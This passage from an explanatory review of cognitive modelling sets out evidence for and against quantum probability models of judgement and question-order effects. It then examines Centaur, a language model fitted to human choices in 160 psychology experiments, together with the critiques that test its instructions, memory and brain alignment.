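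Their two experiments were weaker tests. In one, the proportions differed by 7.6 percentage points, but with just over 100 people in each order, a difference had to exceed about 12 points to be statistically significant.

In 2014, Wang, Busemeyer and two colleagues ran a much larger test on 70 national surveys in the United States, each with 651 to 3,006 people, and found good agreement with the equality. Busemeyer and Wang plotted the change in "yes, then no" answers between the two orders against the change in "no, then yes" answers. If the equality holds, one should rise exactly as much as the other falls. The correlation was −0.82.

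Many of the surveys covered the same topics. Of the 66 from the Pew Research Center, 26 asked about the president's performance and the direction of the country, and another 15 asked about Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. Surveys in which question order made no difference satisfy the equality automatically, so they do not test the quantum model against classical ones.

### Why a good fit may mean little

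The psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000) that a close match between a model and data is not enough to support the model. A model that could have fitted every plausible result gains no support from fitting the one that occurred, so we also need to know which results the model could not have matched, whether the data were precise enough to exclude those results, and whether any of them were likely beforehand.

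The Linda calculation is weak evidence by this standard, because we chose the angles to produce the fallacy. If we move the state vector to a point between the two lines, 30° from "feminist" and 20° from "bank teller", the probability of "bank teller" becomes 0.88 and that of "feminist, then bank teller" stays at 0.31. The fallacy disappears, so the model could have fit either result. The model does exclude some results, such as "feminist, then bank teller" being more probable than "feminist", because the second projection cannot make the vector longer.

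The QQ equality does much better, because there was a real risk that its prediction would be wrong. In the Clinton and Gore poll, a difference of five or six percentage points between the orders would have been statistically significant, and the Rose and Jackson poll shows that real surveys can produce a difference of 15. Busemeyer and Wang also reject the suggestion that quantum models fit better only because they are more complex. They cite a statistical comparison that accounted for complexity and strongly favoured the quantum model over a leading traditional model of decisions.

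Whether other results were likely depends on the alternative models. Wang and Busemeyer argued that classical models do not generally predict the equality. If a plausible classical model does predict it, the surveys are still evidence against models that don't, but they do not favour the quantum model over that classical one.

### Equations that the surveys do not satisfy

Another prediction of the simplest quantum models fails. If a model represents each answer as a single line, the probability of saying yes to the second question after yes to the first depends only on the angle between the lines. It must therefore be the same in both orders, and the same as the probability of saying no after no. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, call these requirements the Grand Reciprocity equations.

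The equations can fail badly, as the figures for Clinton and Gore show. The following four percentages should all be equal. Among people who first said yes to Clinton, 92% then said yes to Gore, and among those who first said no to Clinton, 62% then said no to Gore. When the question about Gore came first, 74% of those who said yes to him then said yes to Clinton, and 89% of those who said no to him then said no to Clinton.

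Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the equations on the 70 surveys and Wang and Busemeyer's two experiments. The equations failed in 65 of the 72 cases. In the other seven, question order had no significant effect, so a classical model could explain the answers just as well.

Pothos and Busemeyer reply that the equations apply only when every answer is a single line, and that the models they use for real data have larger subspaces. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues accept this. If "yes" is a plane, people who say yes can end up at different points in it, depending on where they started, and so have different chances of saying yes to the next question. But a theorist who adds dimensions needs some reason for them besides the failure of the simpler model. Proponents often assume that there are elementary questions whose answers are single lines, so Boyer-Kassem and colleagues suggest looking for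 such questions and testing the equations on them.

The failure is also weaker evidence about individuals than it might seem. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that the equations hold for each person, and therefore for the population average, even if the angle between the lines differs from person to person. But a survey does not measure that average, since the people who say yes to the first question may have different angles from those who say no.

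For example, suppose half of the population always says yes to the first question and has an angle of 0°, so they also say yes to the second. The other half always says no to the first and has an angle of 90°, so they say yes to the second. Each person satisfies the equations, but the combined survey answers do not, because everyone who says yes to the first question says yes to the second, while nobody who says no to the first says no to the second. So the results refute a model in which everyone shares the same two pairs of lines, but they do not rule out that some individuals can be modelled in a plane.

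### Asking about Linda in both orders

The same team tested the explanation of the conjunction fallacy more directly in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016). They asked French students two yes-or-no questions, such as whether Linda was a feminist and whether she was a bank teller. Some students heard the questions in one order and some in the other. The team ran seven tests using four stories known to produce the fallacy, with 302 to 496 students in each test.

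The reciprocity equations failed in all seven tests. The QQ equality, which applies for any number of dimensions, clearly failed in one of the two tests with Linda. In that test, 55% of students gave different answers to the two questions when the bank teller question came first, but 35% did when it came second. The other six tests did not reject the equality after a strict correction for running seven tests, though two of them would have without it.

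The quantum model can produce the fallacy only if question order affects the answers. In two of the seven tests, any such effect was smaller than 10 percentage points, which Boyer-Kassem and colleagues treated as negligible. This result is less decisive than the failure of the QQ equality, because they chose the threshold themselves and one of the two stories showed an order effect in a separate test on paper. They also relied on earlier studies to show that these stories produce the fallacy.

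Their counts for Linda can be compared more directly with the model. In the test where the equality failed, 7.8% of students said that Linda was a bank teller when asked this first. When the feminist question came first, only 2.7% said yes to both. The model's explanation of the fallacy requires the second figure to be higher than the first. It was higher in the other test with Linda, at 2.7% compared with 1.3%, but these percentages represent only four and two students. People may answer a yes-or-no question differently from how they rate a probability, but the model calculates both from the same projections.

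Pothos and Busemeyer point to a 2018 study by James Yearsley and Jennifer Trueblood that found order effects and conjunction fallacies together, as the quantum model predicts, with fallacies no larger than the model allows. Overall, the mixed evidence counts against the claim that quantum interference explains the conjunction fallacy in general, but interference might still explain some cases.

### Classical probability with errors

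Fintan Costello and Paul Watts explain the fallacy without changing the rules of probability. In their model, a person estimates how probable an event is by recalling or imagining a sample of cases and counting those in which the event occurs. The person miscounts each case with a small probability d. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is:

(1 − 2d) × P + d

Errors therefore push estimates towards 0.5. The model also assumes that people make more errors when they check for two things at once. Suppose the true probability is 0.05 for "bank teller" and 0.04 for "feminist and bank teller", and people miscount 10% of cases for the first and 15% for the second. The average estimates are 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.14 and 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.178. The conjunction seems more probable, although people are counting according to classical rules. Estimates also vary at random, so some people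 would commit the fallacy even if the average for the conjunction were lower.

This model also has adjustable numbers, so fitting the Linda result is no better evidence for it than for the quantum model. The two models differ more clearly when people estimate several related probabilities. Suppose people judge how likely it is that two events both happen, that only the first happens, that only the second happens, and that neither happens. The four probabilities add up to 1 in classical theory, and also in the quantum model if people consider the events in a fixed order. In the noise model, the average sum is more than 1, because errors raise low probabilities more than they reduce high ones. With an error rate of 15% for each combination, the average sum is 1.3.

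Costello, Watts and Fisher, in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, tested predictions of this kind in four experiments. People's estimates departed from classical theory in the way the noise model predicts, even for pairs of events that should be compatible under the quantum model. They also tested pairs in which one event causes the other. In the quantum model, people consider the cause first, so they should often judge the conjunction more probable than the effect but rarely more probable than the cause. But people made both mistakes equally often.

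These results are stronger evidence against the quantum model than a second explanation of the Linda problem would be, because they concern quantities that the model cannot adjust. Pothos and Busemeyer acknowledge that the quantum model does not predict the observed sums and that its supporters had not yet answered this challenge. They object that the noise model has no consistent account of conditional probabilities, which limits how much it can explain about question order, and that some experiments contradict it. Supporters of the quantum model have since developed a version that combines quantum rules with random sampling. It may fit people's estimates better, but it would do so partly through the same kind of noise that Costello and Watts proposed.

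Classical models can also produce the QQ equality. According to *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021), Costello and Watts argued in 2018 that order effects come from classical probability with some noise. Also in 2018, David Kellen and colleagues responded to a challenge from Wang and Busemeyer's team to find a classical explanation. They proposed a class of classical "repeat-choice" models in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*.

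A simple example of our own shows how this is possible. Suppose 60% of people have settled opinions about Clinton and Gore and give the same answers in either order. A quarter of this group trust one man but not the other. The remaining 40% of people have no settled opinion. Of these, 30% say yes if the first question is about Clinton, and 80% if it is about Gore. On the second question, they repeat their first answer with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise give the opposite one.

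The proportion who give different answers is then 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.23 in both orders, as the QQ equality requires. The order still affects the ratings of people without settled opinions. Clinton's rises from 30% when his name comes first to 68% when it comes second, while Gore's falls from 80% to 38%. Each rating moves in the same direction as in the Gallup poll. The group with settled opinions can have any combination of views, so the reciprocity equations need not hold.

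Pothos and Busemeyer reply that it is easier to construct a model for a known result than to predict it. They are right that the quantum model deserves credit for the prediction, since nobody seems to have looked for this pattern in surveys before. In our example, the equality depends on assuming that people switch answers equally often in both orders, whereas in the quantum model it follows from the general rules. But the successful prediction does not establish that people's minds work by projection, because the repeat-choice process would produce the same equality. The same kind of mimicry made it impossible to tell serial from parallel search by Sternberg's response times.

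### Mental steps or only their statistics

The quantum model could be a claim about how answers vary or about the steps that lead to them. Pothos and Busemeyer present the rules as a general theory of how to combine and update probabilities, which is closest to Marr's top level. But their explanation of the Linda problem describes a process in which people consider feminism first, change their state of mind, and then consider bank telling from the new point of view. Wang and Busemeyer compare projection to a statistical procedure that fits a person's beliefs to the features of an answer. Evidence that the model's probabilities are right would not show that people carry out such a procedure.

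The most testable claim about this process is that giving an answer changes a person's state. In one series of experiments, people saw two images, one pleasant and then one unpleasant or the reverse, and always rated the second. Half the time they also rated the first, and this made their rating of the second more extreme, as a quantum model had predicted. In another experiment, people read a series of pieces of evidence against a defendant whom they initially assumed to be innocent. The quantum model predicts that people will change their minds more slowly if they give their opinion more often along the way, because each answer can return them to "innocent". People did change their minds more slowly, and a model based on classical updating did not reproduce this. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) extended research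 on the order of evidence and the effect of giving a judgement by studying a wider sample of the population.

These findings are good evidence that answering a question does more than reveal an existing opinion, but weaker evidence for the projection model. Social psychologists had already proposed that answering a question draws attention to some information and makes it easier to remember, which could affect later judgements without projection.

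The proposed steps handle repeated questions poorly. Suppose a person says that Linda is a feminist, then that she is a bank teller, and then hears the feminist question again. In the plane, the state vector is now on the "bank teller" line, so the probability of another yes to "feminist" is only 0.41. But people can usually remember what they said a moment ago. Pothos and Busemeyer mention that memory complicates such experiments, though one study found the predicted differences between compatible and incompatible questions. More recent quantum models include a record of recent answers. This makes them more realistic, but also means the original state vector left out something that affects people's answers.

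So the evidence supports some quantum predictions about the statistics of answers more strongly than it supports the steps the model assumes. To test those steps, researchers would need to find out independently, perhaps by asking people to think aloud, whether they consider the parts of a conjunction in the assumed order. They would also need to show that changing this order changes the size of the conjunction fallacy.

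### Bets that lose whatever happens

Pothos and Busemeyer also claim that quantum probability can be a standard of rational judgement. Their argument uses the Dutch book theorem, which concerns combinations of bets that are certain to lose money.

Suppose a bettor uses the probabilities from our plane as prices for betting tickets. She will pay 31 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and she will sell for 3 cents a ticket that pays $1 if Linda is a bank teller. A bookmaker sells her the first ticket and buys the second, which leaves her down 28 cents. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, both tickets pay $1 and the payouts cancel. If Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, the bettor owes the bookmaker another $1. If Linda is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays. The bettor loses at least 28 cents in every case.

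Classical probabilities protect people from such losses. Pothos and Busemeyer say that quantum probabilities also meet the conditions of the theorem, so quantum judgements are rational on the same basis. Their claim holds for bets on a single set of compatible questions, where the quantum and classical rules agree. It can also hold for incompatible questions if measuring one thing changes the other, because no single set of facts then settles both bets.

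People's answers can be like this. One ticket might pay if Anna says yes when we ask her first whether Linda is a bank teller, and another if she says yes to both questions when we ask about feminism first. Anna cannot answer in both orders from the same initial state of mind, so prices of 3 cents for the first ticket and 31 cents for the second are reasonable, and a bookmaker cannot exploit them in the same way. Quantum probability may therefore be a sound guide for predicting what people will say.

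But Linda's job does not depend on the order in which anyone thinks about her. The same facts settle both original tickets, so the woman who buys and sells them at those prices still loses. Pothos and Busemeyer accept this reasoning in the Scandinavian example, since anyone can check hair and eye colour together. They say that people who commit the fallacy there mistakenly treat compatible questions as incompatible.

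They think Linda's case may be different because "bank teller" could mean something else to a person who is already thinking about feminism. If so, the two tickets are about different things and the person has not contradicted herself. But classical probability also allows statements with different meanings to have different probabilities, so this defence does not need quantum rules. Pothos and Busemeyer themselves report that people still commit the fallacy despite many attempts to make sure they understand the statements as intended.

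Even complete protection from sure losses would be only a minimum requirement. A person who says there is a 90% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 10% chance that she is not has that protection, however poorly those numbers match the evidence.

Pothos and Busemeyer also suggest that quantum reasoning takes less effort, because a person only has to keep small groups of questions consistent, rather than every possible combination. That might explain why people depart from classical probability when they are in a hurry or the subject is unfamiliar, but the bookmaker would still be guaranteed a profit of at least 28 cents.

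## Centaur, a language model fitted to 160 psychology experiments

Cognitive models are usually built for one kind of task, such as forming the past tense, choosing between gambles or searching memory. Some psychologists have long wanted a single theory that covers all such tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented Centaur as a step towards one in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained a language model on choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted other people's choices better than specialised cognitive models did. Most critics accept that Centaur predicts well on familiar experiments, but they dispute whether such a system can explain anything about the mind.

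### Training on ten million choices

According to The New York Times (2025), Binz could not modify a large language model until 2023, when Meta released the first version of Llama. Centaur uses a later version, Llama 3.1 70B, which has about 70 billion adjustable numbers.

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Binz and colleagues rewrote each experiment by hand as text. Each text covers one person's whole session, beginning with the instructions. In a slot-machine experiment, for example, the text describes two machines, B and C, then lists what happened on each turn, such as the person pressing C and losing 8 points, then pressing B and getting nothing. Training penalized only errors in predicting the person's choices, so the model learned to predict what people did, including their mistakes.

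Binz and colleagues left Llama's own matrices unchanged and added a small correction to each. If a layer of Llama turns a vector x into xW, the same layer in Centaur computes:

xW + α × xL₁L₂

The matrix L₁ reduces the vector to eight numbers, L₂ expands these to the length of the output, and α sets the size of the correction. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W contains a million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ contain 8,000 each. The added matrices amount to 0.15% of Llama's parameters, or about 100 million free parameters, whereas a typical cognitive model has a handful.

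### Predicting new people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues measured fit by the negative log-likelihood. For each choice, they took the probability p that the model gave to what the person actually did, calculated −ln p, and averaged the results. A lower score means a better fit. The value of −ln p is 0.22 when p is 80%, 0.69 when p is 50% (the same as guessing between two options) and 2.30 when p is 10%.

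Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. It scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for the specialised cognitive models, where lower is better. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment. Its average advantage over them was 0.13, calculated from unrounded scores, which is like giving a person's choice a probability of 57% instead of 50%. Versions of Llama trained further for other purposes, such as following instructions, did no better than the original, so the improvement came from the human data.

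But some of Centaur's advantage came from having each person's earlier choices in its input. The cognitive models used the same parameter values for everyone, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the text of the session. When Binz and colleagues removed the earlier choices in two experiments, Centaur only matched the cognitive models.

In a harder test, the model takes part in an experiment and has its own choices fed back to it. Binz and colleagues did this with the two-step task, a game in which the player first chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the player chooses one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of having treasure changes slowly during the game.

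Psychologists use the game to distinguish two ways of learning. Suppose a rocket flies to the planet it usually doesn't go to, and the player finds treasure there. A "model-free" learner tends to choose the same rocket again because it led to a reward. A "model-based" learner works out where each rocket is likely to go, and so tends to switch to the other rocket. If the best alien has treasure 60% of the time on one planet and 40% on the other, the rocket that usually goes to the first planet has a value of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, and the other has a value of 0.46. Some people learn one way, some the other, and some combine the two. Centaur's simulated players showed the same variety, so it had learned more than how an average person plays.

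In another experiment, people predicted how a player would act in four economic games. Some players were human and others were artificial agents with matched statistics. Centaur, simulating a participant, was right 64% of the time about human players but only 35% of the time about artificial ones. The people in the original study had also found the artificial players harder to predict. This is good evidence that Centaur succeeds and fails in a human-like pattern, since a system that was simply good at finding regularities might have predicted both kinds of player. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* reported the 64% as Centaur's accuracy across a series of experiments, but the figure covers only its predictions about human players in this one.

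Binz and colleagues then tried experiments that were not in the training data. They gave these scores:

| Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of rockets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Game with three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's training data included the rocket version of the first game, and games with two machines or more than three, but no experiments on logical reasoning. Scores in different rows can't be compared because the experiments offer different numbers of options.

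The cognitive models were at a disadvantage here because they used parameter values fitted to the most similar experiment in Psych-101. The score of 0.98 is close to the 1.10 for guessing among three options, so it mainly shows that values fitted to two machines don't work well for three. Da Pelo and colleagues report that a similar model of the two-step task scores 0.59 when its five parameters are fitted to other people in the carpet experiment. Centaur still does better, but by 0.08 instead of 0.10.

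In six further new experiments, Centaur scored significantly better than Llama in five.

### Removing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur makes use of the instructions. They took the four tasks on which it had fitted people best and changed the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions and kept the record of what each person saw and did.
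- They replaced the instructions with a false one, which was to answer J every time and ignore everything else.
- They deleted everything except the choices, leaving only a sequence of letters.

With missing or false instructions, Centaur still predicted people better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks, and when given only the choices, it did so on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers. But its fit was significantly better with the true instructions than in any altered condition, so it must have made some use of the text they removed.

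The sequences of letters are the best evidence for their conclusion. Nobody could do the task from such a sequence, so Centaur must have been using patterns in the choices. The false instruction is weaker evidence, because Centaur was trained to predict what a person would do next, and the person in the record often pressed other keys. Someone who understood the instruction could read the same record and conclude that the person was ignoring the instruction.

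Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the idea that such models rely on shortcuts more widely. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the text in 27 experiments. For an experiment with k options, they calculated how much of the original advantage over guessing remained:

(ln k − score with altered text) / (ln k − score with original text)

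For example, if a model scores 0.50 with the original text and 0.53 without the instructions on a task with two options, the result is (0.69 − 0.53) / (0.69 − 0.50), or 0.84. The average without the instructions was also 0.84. Shortening the instructions and replacing what people saw and the results they received with phrases such as "a shape" and "some points" lowered the average to −0.12. With only the choices and a minimal instruction, it was −0.26.

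So these models depended heavily on the information people had used, and Liu and Ding's results with letter sequences do not extend to most experiments. But the negative scores probably exaggerate this dependence, because a model with no useful information could score zero by giving every option the same probability. A negative score means the model made confident wrong predictions, perhaps because the altered text was unlike anything in its training data.

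Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three objects and the trials were unrelated. It did change them in an experiment where each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer. This is evidence against the models using a crude shortcut that treats every session as a sequence with the same kind of pattern.

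They also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters, given large enough added matrices, predicted new participants as well as their own reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. Larger models did better on 18 unfamiliar experiments, but only three of the fourteen models trained on Psych-101 beat the best model without that training on those experiments. This training therefore helped much more reliably with familiar experiments than with new ones.

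### Better memory than people have

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur on short-term memory. The journalist Cathleen O'Grady reports in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025) that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven. In a test of reaction time, the team could also prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond, far too fast for a person.

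The memory result is a serious problem for the claim that Centaur uses the same process as people. Psych-101 included an experiment on memory for digits, and Centaur predicted people's answers better than a cognitive model did. It had apparently learned how people respond to lists of the usual lengths without acquiring the memory limit that explains those responses. A theory of short-term memory should predict that people will fail on much longer lists. The reaction-time result matters less, because nothing in how Centaur works connects the response times in its text to how long its own internal processes take.

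Language models have a similar problem when used as models of reading. Psychologists often measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives the word. The usual hypothesis is that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal. For several years, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. But *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes how this relationship reversed in studies from about 2022 onwards. The newest models predict many words much better than readers do.

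Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to memory. Most people cannot complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but a language model is likely to have learned that the next word is "Tupelo". A child has heard or read at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3's training data contained up to 15 trillion. Language models also retain the text they are given almost perfectly. When a passage appears a second time, they give its words probabilities close to 100%, but people cannot predict them nearly as well.

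Several experiments support this explanation. Models fit reading times better when researchers train them on less text, show them only the last few words, or make them give more weight to recent words, even though these changes make the models worse at predicting text.

A model that matches human predictions may compute them differently from people. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared three language models with people who had guessed the missing last words of 3,085 sentences. The final probabilities from two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia, had a correlation of 0.92. But when the researchers converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, they found that Pythia's developed gradually, whereas GPT-2's changed sharply at the last layer. The two models reached similar predictions through different processes, so a good fit to human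 guesses doesn't show which model's process is closer to the human one.

### Predicting response times from choices

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur against human response times using Hick's law, the regularity that people respond more slowly when they are more uncertain which option to choose. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, the sum of −p × ln p over the options. It is 0.69 when two options are equally likely and 0.33 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%.

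The researchers calculated the entropy of Centaur's predictions for nearly four million choices and used it in a regression to predict how long people took to make each choice. The regression accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% using Llama's predictions and 77% using those of the cognitive models.

Da Pelo and colleagues object that this prediction adds no independent evidence, because the entropy depends only on the choice probabilities that Centaur had learned to predict. They are right that it gives no information about how long steps take inside Centaur. But the training objective did not include response times, and Hick's law might have failed in these experiments, so the successful prediction supports both the law and the accuracy of Centaur's probabilities. Any other model with the same probabilities would have done equally well.

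### Matching Centaur on the two-step task

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that models without Centaur's training could match it on the two-step task. They gave five general-purpose language models information about the game, asked each model for each decision 150 times, and counted how often it agreed with the human player. Lower scores are better. Llama 4 Maverick did best of the five, with about 0.54, and the others scored between 0.55 and 0.58. Centaur's published score was 0.51. In an approximate test, Centaur's lead over Maverick was not statistically significant, but its leads over the other four models were.

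The comparison is less damaging to Centaur than it seems, because the information included which planet each rocket would reach on the current trial and which aliens would hand over treasure, which human players don't know when they choose. When Da Pelo and colleagues withheld the current rewards from two of the models, their scores worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, close to the 0.69 for guessing. The original scores also came from only 300 decisions. The experiment still shows that a system can approach Centaur's score by using information that people lack, which is a good reason not to infer a human process from the score.

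Their other criticism concerns Centaur's structure. Using the scoring method described earlier, they listed four mechanisms that a human-like model of the game should have:

- It updates its estimates immediately after each reward.
- It combines the chances of reaching each planet with the value of what is there.
- It remembers the first choice until the reward arrives.
- Its memory has a limited capacity.

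They credited Centaur only with the third, so its ratio of functional to structural design was 4.72, well above 1, which they treat as the boundary.

The judgement that Centaur lacks a memory limit agrees with Bowers's result, but the first two judgements are harder to defend. Da Pelo and colleagues note that Centaur's matrices stay fixed during the game and that it has no explicit table of where the rockets go. But its activations change with every new line of text, so they could contain updated reward estimates and an equivalent of the table. Checking this would require examining and altering those activations, as researchers have done with language models that add numbers.

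### Comparing activations with brain scans

Binz and colleagues also tested whether training on human choices had made Centaur's activations more similar to brain activity. They used scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task. They gave Centaur the text of each person's game and recorded its activations before every choice and after every reward. They then compressed each vector of activations into a shorter one, keeping most of the variation.

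For each brain region, they used a linear regression to predict activity from the compressed vector:

predicted activity = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here the x values are the numbers in the vector, and the regression chooses b and the weights w to fit the measured activity, with a penalty for large weights. Binz and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each person and brain region on two blocks of scans and tested it on a third block. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured activity.

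Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's at every layer Binz and colleagues compared. Their highest average correlation was about 0.37. The internal quantities of a conventional cognitive model predicted brain activity much less accurately. Centaur's predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press the buttons. Binz and colleagues therefore suggest that this result may just reflect how well Centaur predicts choices.

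A second test used scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences. Averaged over the layers, the correlation was only 0.007 higher for Centaur than for Llama (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the difference was not significant at any single layer. The test was mainly meant to check that training on experiments had not weakened the match with the brain in an unrelated task, and the result supports that. But such a small gain is very weak evidence that Centaur processes language in a more human way than Llama does.

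A successful regression shows that the activations contain information related to activity in a brain region. It does not show that the model and the region perform the same calculation, because the regression can perform a step that the model does not. Suppose activity in a region equals twice the difference between two rewards. If a model stores both rewards but never subtracts them, the regression can still predict the activity perfectly by doing the subtraction itself, with weights of 2 and −2 on the rewards.

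Da Pelo and colleagues tested how easily a model could achieve a high correlation with brain data. They showed language models an example of typical activity in 14 brain regions and had them generate similar sets of numbers during the game. The best model's numbers had an average correlation of 0.93 with human activity, although their sizes were often wrong. If some regions are always more active than others, a model can get a high score by repeating the same pattern on every trial, so a high correlation may have a trivial cause. This does not undermine Centaur's 0.37, which measured something different and came from its activations, not from copying an example.

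### From prediction to a theory

Bowers compares Centaur and a person to a digital and an analog clock, which show the same time but have different mechanisms. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, which he wrote with colleagues, argues that even a version of Centaur with human limits would not necessarily offer any theoretical insight. It also argues that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely enough on the effects that matter most to psychological theories.

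*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur specifies no mechanism, and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. Its difficulty with artificial players in the economic games does not answer this objection, because it was simulating a human predictor and had not been trained on the choices of machines. A good fit only weakly supports a model that could have fitted many other results, as with the quantum models of judgement.

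*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes that Centaur is a general model of many mental abilities. It describes the 160 experiments as 160 examples of one task, in which Centaur receives the initial text and its own earlier outputs and produces the next output. But different procedures can produce that output, so this description does not settle what Centaur computes.

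Binz and colleagues had already described prediction as a first step and left the task of turning Centaur into a theory to future research. Binz told BBC Science Focus that he hoped such models would later help researchers "learn something about the human mind". He has also suggested trying out experiments on Centaur before recruiting people. This could save effort, but it is riskiest for the most original experiments, where Centaur's predictions are least reliable.

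The best argument for Centaur is that it once helped researchers find a simpler model. In an earlier experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts rated them positively. The experts' reliability ranged from 90% for the first to 60% for the fourth. Binz and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to write intermediate steps before it answers, to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

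Binz and colleagues turned this suggestion into a model and compared it with others using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the total negative log-likelihood plus 2 for every fitted parameter. Lower values are better. The new model's AIC was 181.7, better than those of the three models in the original study but much worse than Centaur's 72.5. The gap suggested that people's choices contained a pattern the new model had missed.

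They then examined the ten choices for which Centaur's advantage was greatest. In all ten, people chose the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert preferred it. In one case, the person chose product A, which the first and fourth experts rated positively, over product B, which the second, third and fourth experts rated positively.

Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two scores. One score counts the positive ratings. The other gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the most reliable expert always outweighs the other three combined. If the second score makes up 90% of the average, A gets 0.9 × 1.125 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.21 and B gets 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.09, so the model predicts a preference for A. The revised model had an AIC of 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's, with only two adjustable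 numbers for each person.

This contributes to psychology whether or not Centaur works like a person. The researchers only needed it to identify which choices were predictable, so that they could then look for an explanation. Oh and Gobet recommend using their smaller models this way too, to estimate how well any theory could predict a given experiment. They advise against relying on such estimates for experiments unlike those in the training data.

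Binz and colleagues designed the revised model after looking at some of the choices on which they then scored it, so a test on new people would be more convincing. They also concluded that people combine two simple strategies instead of adding up weighted ratings. The model's fit cannot establish this, because an average of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. In the example above, we get the same scores by giving the experts weights of 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125. The evidence counts against the original study's weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but a person who adds up the ratings with the steeper weights would make the same choices as one who combines the two strategies.

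### Proposals for better tests

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) proposes four stages for comparing such models with people. Researchers first adapt the task so that the model and people face the same problem. They then state a linking hypothesis, compare the model's results with human data, and finally compare different models or altered versions of the same model.

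Shah and colleagues give the example of a test in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. Researchers have turned the pictures into digits so that language models can take the test. One linking hypothesis equates the model's answer with a person's answer, another uses the surprisal of the correct answer as a measure of difficulty, and a third compares the number of intermediate steps a model writes with the time people take. A model might match people under one hypothesis but not another, so Shah and colleagues recommend trying several and stating them explicitly.

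They also recommend concentrating on the conditions that distinguish rival theories, because a good average score can hide a failure there. Suppose 95 of 100 choices are predictable under any theory and the other five distinguish between two theories. One model gives people's choices a probability of 80% in the 95 easy cases but only 20% in the other five. Another gives them 74% throughout. The first model has the better average score (0.29 compared with 0.30, where lower is better), although it is wrong about the only choices that could decide between the theories.

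Shah and colleagues cite Centaur as an example of how broad evidence can strengthen a claim about a model, since a match across many experiments is less likely to be a coincidence. Oh and Gobet point out that each person in Psych-101 took part in only one experiment, so the data can't be used to test whether a model captures how the same person behaves across different tasks. They suggest collecting data from people who complete several tasks.

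Comparing altered models can reveal which features produce a match. Oh and Linzen propose building language models with human-like memory, which could include training them on about as many words as a child encounters. They also propose new experiments to measure how closely the models' predictions match those of readers. The same approach could test Bowers's objection to Centaur. Researchers could train two versions on Psych-101, one with full access to the earlier text and one whose access fades, then test both on lists of digits longer than any in the training data. If only the version with fading access failed at about the same length as people and confused the same digits, that would be evidence that the memory limit, and not just training on human answers, produced the match.

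## How language models add two numbers

Nobody has worked out which procedure Centaur uses to predict people's choices, but researchers have made much more progress on how language models add. They have tracked the numbers inside several models from layer to layer, and changed them to test whether the answer changes as it should if the model uses a proposed procedure. The models they studied are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the strongest current models may add differently.

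### Adding by turning

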